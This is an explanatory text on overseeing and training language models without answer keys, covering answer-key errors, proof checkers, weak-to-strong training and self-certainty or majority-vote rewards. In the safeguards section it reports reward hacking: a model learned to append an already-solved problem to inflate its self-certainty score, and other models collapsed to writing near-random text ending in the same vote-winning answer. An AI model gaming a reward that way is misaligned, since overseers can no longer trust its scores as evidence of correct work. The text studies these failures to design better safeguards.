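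Errors in the answer key matter more as the model gets better. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 others. The model appears to be wrong 60 times but is right in 50 of those cases. Its true error rate is 1%, but an audit of 300 random answers against this key would find about 18 apparent errors, or 6%. The key would also make good confidence scores look bad, because many of the answers counted as confident errors would be correct.

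An overseer can reduce the problem by having independent experts review every disagreement. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes such a procedure for the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. Models flag doubtful labels, but people decide whether to change them. The paper also suggests reviewing a random set of labels that no model flagged, to estimate how many errors remain. Without that step, the review would miss any mistake that the models and the original labels share.

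### Claims that a program can check

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes settle a claim without relying on the model's confidence or a reference answer. A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and its proof, both written in a formal language, and uses a small program to test whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The test doesn't use the model's probabilities, so a valid proof passes even if the model gave it a low chance of working.

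This lets an overseer accept results that would be very hard to find and slow to check by hand. Chandra and colleagues cite two famous problems that AI agents solved in 2026, each with a formal proof: the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", about random networks. In the earlier example, if 600 of the 1,000 answers came with proofs that passed the checker, the overseer could accept those and use confidence only to sort the other 400.

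A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but a mistake would be easy to miss because the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A failed proof is weak evidence against a claim, since the claim may be true and the proof incomplete.

Much of what people ask models has no such formal version. Even in physics, a calculation begins with choices about how to represent the system, and a checker can't verify that those choices fit the real system. For medical advice or a summary of a news story, an overseer would still need confidence scores and a random sample of answers that someone can check.

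## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence?

Training a model to be more confident or more consistent in its answers usually makes it more accurate at first, sometimes nearly as much as training on correct answers would. If the training continues on a large set of problems, accuracy tends to fall while confidence keeps rising. The training mainly strengthens answers the model already favours, which helps when they are right but also reinforces its mistakes.

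Researchers try this because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody can write an answer key for questions that people cannot grade. The model's own certainty costs almost nothing to compute, and on many tasks it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. (Rewards that score stated confidence against known answers, described earlier, still need the answers.)

### Learning from a weaker model

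An early version of the idea used a strong model's confidence to overrule a poor teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how people might train models more capable than themselves, with a weak model standing in for the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger base model on those labels, mistakes included, and calculated

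performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on a range of language tasks when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already had the relevant abilities, so the weak teacher's labels only had to bring them out.

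The figure rose to nearly 80% when they added a term to the loss that let the student keep its own confident answers. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes this loss as

loss = (1 − γ) × CE(student, weak label) + γ × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training, and γ grows from 0 to a set maximum as training proceeds. Suppose the student predicts that a claim is true and the teacher has labelled it false. The loss on this example alone is lowest when the student gives "true" a probability of γ, so minimizing it keeps the student's answer at "true" if γ is 0.7 and switches it to "false" if γ is 0.3. The loss works the same way whether the student is right or the teacher has correctly labelled a myth false.

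The confidence term did not help everywhere. Training through a series of intermediate models worked better on chess puzzles, and on the preference data for ChatGPT the student stayed far below its ceiling. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later found only a slight benefit from the term in GPT-2 models. Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be too easy, because future models may have learned to imitate human errors, whereas GPT-4 may not have been able to imitate a small model's errors easily.

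### Rewards without an answer key

Much of the work since then drops the teacher altogether. The main methods differ in what they maximise:

| Method | Quantity that training or search maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ), the average distance of the token probabilities from a uniform distribution U |
| Entropy minimisation | −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ), which is highest when each token is nearly certain |
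| Majority vote | 1 if a reply's final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 |
| Mutual predictability | The sum of the log probabilities of all labels, each predicted from the others |

Here n is the number of tokens in a reply and pₜ is the model's distribution for token t. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a distribution that gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each has a self-certainty of 0.43 and an entropy of 0.94. A distribution that gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a self-certainty of 2.08 and an entropy of 0.17. Both rewards favour the second distribution, whichever token is right.

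### Two questions that start at 0.6

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. With the KL penalty described earlier, the ideal result of one round of training is

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where p is the probability of the answer that won the vote. Let β be 1, and take two questions with two possible answers each. On the first, the model gives the true answer, Canberra, a probability of 0.6. On the second, it gives 0.6 to the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

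| Rounds | "Canberra" (true) | Knuckle myth (false) | Truth about knuckles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Training makes a sampled reply more likely to be right on the first question and less likely to be right on the second, but its average chance of being right stays at 0.5 throughout. With two possible answers per question, training improves average accuracy only if the model's favoured answer is right on more than half of the questions.

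As with other rewards that sharpen probabilities, the model's confidence ends up well above its accuracy, even if the model was calibrated at the start. Its samples also stop differing in meaning, so semantic entropy can no longer flag the myth.

Each step of real training moves the model only part of the way towards the ideal result. He and colleagues prove that the favoured answer's probability still converges to 1 if each step raises it and the same answer keeps winning the vote. With few samples, a different answer might win. In a vote among 15 replies, an answer with a probability of 0.4 beats one with 0.6 about 21% of the time, so chance in the early rounds could determine whether the model settles on a true answer or a false one.

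They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. For 22 of the problems, training did not change whether the model's default answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

Training on many problems at once can work much better than this. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 base models on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. For each problem, the model wrote seven solutions and became more likely to write the kind with above-average certainty. These are the scores for the 3-billion-parameter model, with two sets of maths questions followed by two of coding questions:

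| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Some gains of this kind come from learning to answer in a usable form. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so it is very unlikely to have learned most of its arithmetic from its own confidence.

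Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes among 32 solutions to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. On competition problems outside the training sets, its peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

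The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, and that answer won every vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel.

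This is worse than the sharpening in the example above. Sharpening alone would leave the model certain that the answer is Canberra, but a model that has learned to answer 0 to everything gets that question wrong too. The proof by He and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the answer that wins the vote has changed.

He et al. compared five rewards on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. They tuned each one separately, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the DAPO dataset. The decline was slowest with self-certainty and majority voting. Rewarding the probability of the whole reply made replies too short, since shorter strings tend to be more probable. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with near certainty.

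### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL, an earlier majority-vote method, raised accuracy above that of the original vote, which sharpening each question separately could never do. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems it had not trained on. Before training, the model's majority vote was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling would produce by chance.

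They explain that one update combines the effects of many problems. In their measurements, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem, so a single wrong vote did little harm. Wrong votes matter when they push the model in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times the size of one, while a hundred in unrelated directions add up to about ten times.

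Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels and comparing the resulting update with the one from clean labels. They measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the estimated cosine was 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1). When they flipped 20% by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, it was 0.29. When they flipped 31% by the same rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly against the clean-label update.

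This resembles what Krestnikov found for training on text, where scattered errors tended to lose out and consistent ones survived. A model might therefore do better on the knuckle question when trained on a large, varied batch than when trained on that question alone, unless training on many of the other questions rewards the same kind of mistake. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they tested only maths.

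Training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers had raised it to 84.5%. The accuracy of single replies rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with correct answers. Majority-vote training therefore achieved most of the gain in single replies, as expected from sharpening, but much less of the gain in the vote. Qwen models are an imperfect test, because earlier work found that they can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

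### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label a whole set of claims as true or false and then trained it on the labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for labels with a high score on

score = α × Σ log P(label of claim i, given claim i and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

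The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, a model could score well by labelling everything "true". The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled claims, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, which helps it escape a bad start.

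The resulting accuracy was close to that of training on correct labels, at 90.9% versus 92.0% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% versus 78.1% on judging GSM8K solutions. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it was 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model scored this assistant about level, on average, with a version trained on human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

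The TruthfulQA result shows that the base model could tell many myths from truths once it had a consistent set of labels to follow. It doesn't establish that coherence favours truths over myths. The true answers in that test contain more denials, so a rule partly based on negation would also make the labels easier to predict from one another. Memorisation may have helped too.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. The most coherent set of behaviours has the shortest description, given the probabilities the pretrained model assigns, and favouring short descriptions guards against overfitting. However, a consistent false belief can also have a short description if it appeared often in the pretraining data.

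The method depends on the model readily applying the desired concept. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing, because nothing in the task indicated that mentioning the sun mattered.

In real use, the model might settle on the wrong concept without anyone noticing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested related methods that use prompts or probes in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced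 labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on maths. Combining several predictors only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so Wen's full method might do better. More broadly, they worry that these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, so a failure there could go unnoticed.

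### Can the training improve calibration?

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) reports better calibration after sharpening, although sharpening should make a calibrated model overconfident. The researchers had models write ten solutions to each question and scored each solution by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, and 0.40 and 0.35 give 0.05. They ranked the solutions by this score, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used it for reinforcement learning.

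| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC-Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 0.208 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 |

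The two largest improvements could have happened without the scores getting any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma was right on 97% of the ARC-Easy questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of its initial calibration error of 0.161. It must have been underconfident, and raising its confidence brought it closer to its accuracy. Phi-2's accuracy rose by almost seven points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 0.80 to 0.81, and the rise in accuracy narrowed the gap between the two.

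There is some evidence that a model's confidence can remain informative about whether its answers are right even as training raises it, at least in a run that stops before accuracy collapses. Zhao and colleagues report that self-certainty separated a model's right and wrong answers on MATH500 better after training with Intuitor than after training on correct answers.

### Which safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, with correct answers, and used it to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough. They also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems, ranked either by the base model's accuracy or by how often its samples agreed. Training then stayed stable for three passes through the data and did about as well as training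 on the full set with correct answers.

Small training sets also seem safe. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. With 32 training problems, accuracy on other problems improved even when the vote was wrong on nearly all of the training problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, which suits brief training on the same questions the model has to answer.

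Keeping the source of the reward fixed during training gave mixed results. Shafayat and colleagues took all their votes from the original model before training, which prevented the collapse with little loss of accuracy. But when Zhao and colleagues used the original model to score self-certainty, the model being trained learned within about 100 steps to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its reply, and its accuracy collapsed. The results probably differ because a fixed vote rewards one particular answer, whereas a fixed scorer rates any text the model writes. Scoring with the current model prevented this exploit, although *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that self-certainty could still rise late in training without a gain in accuracy.

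*Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer each question in two phrasings and uses votes from both. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of these votes held steady, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. This protects against answers that depend on wording, but a well-known myth may be the majority answer however the question is phrased. Keeping only questions on which the samples agree could likewise retain the myths the model repeats most consistently.

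He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking is easier than answering. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, and then partly recovered. The share of correct solutions kept rising throughout, and an instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A model can check a Countdown solution with a line of arithmetic, but to check the claim about knuckles it would need evidence beyond its own answers.
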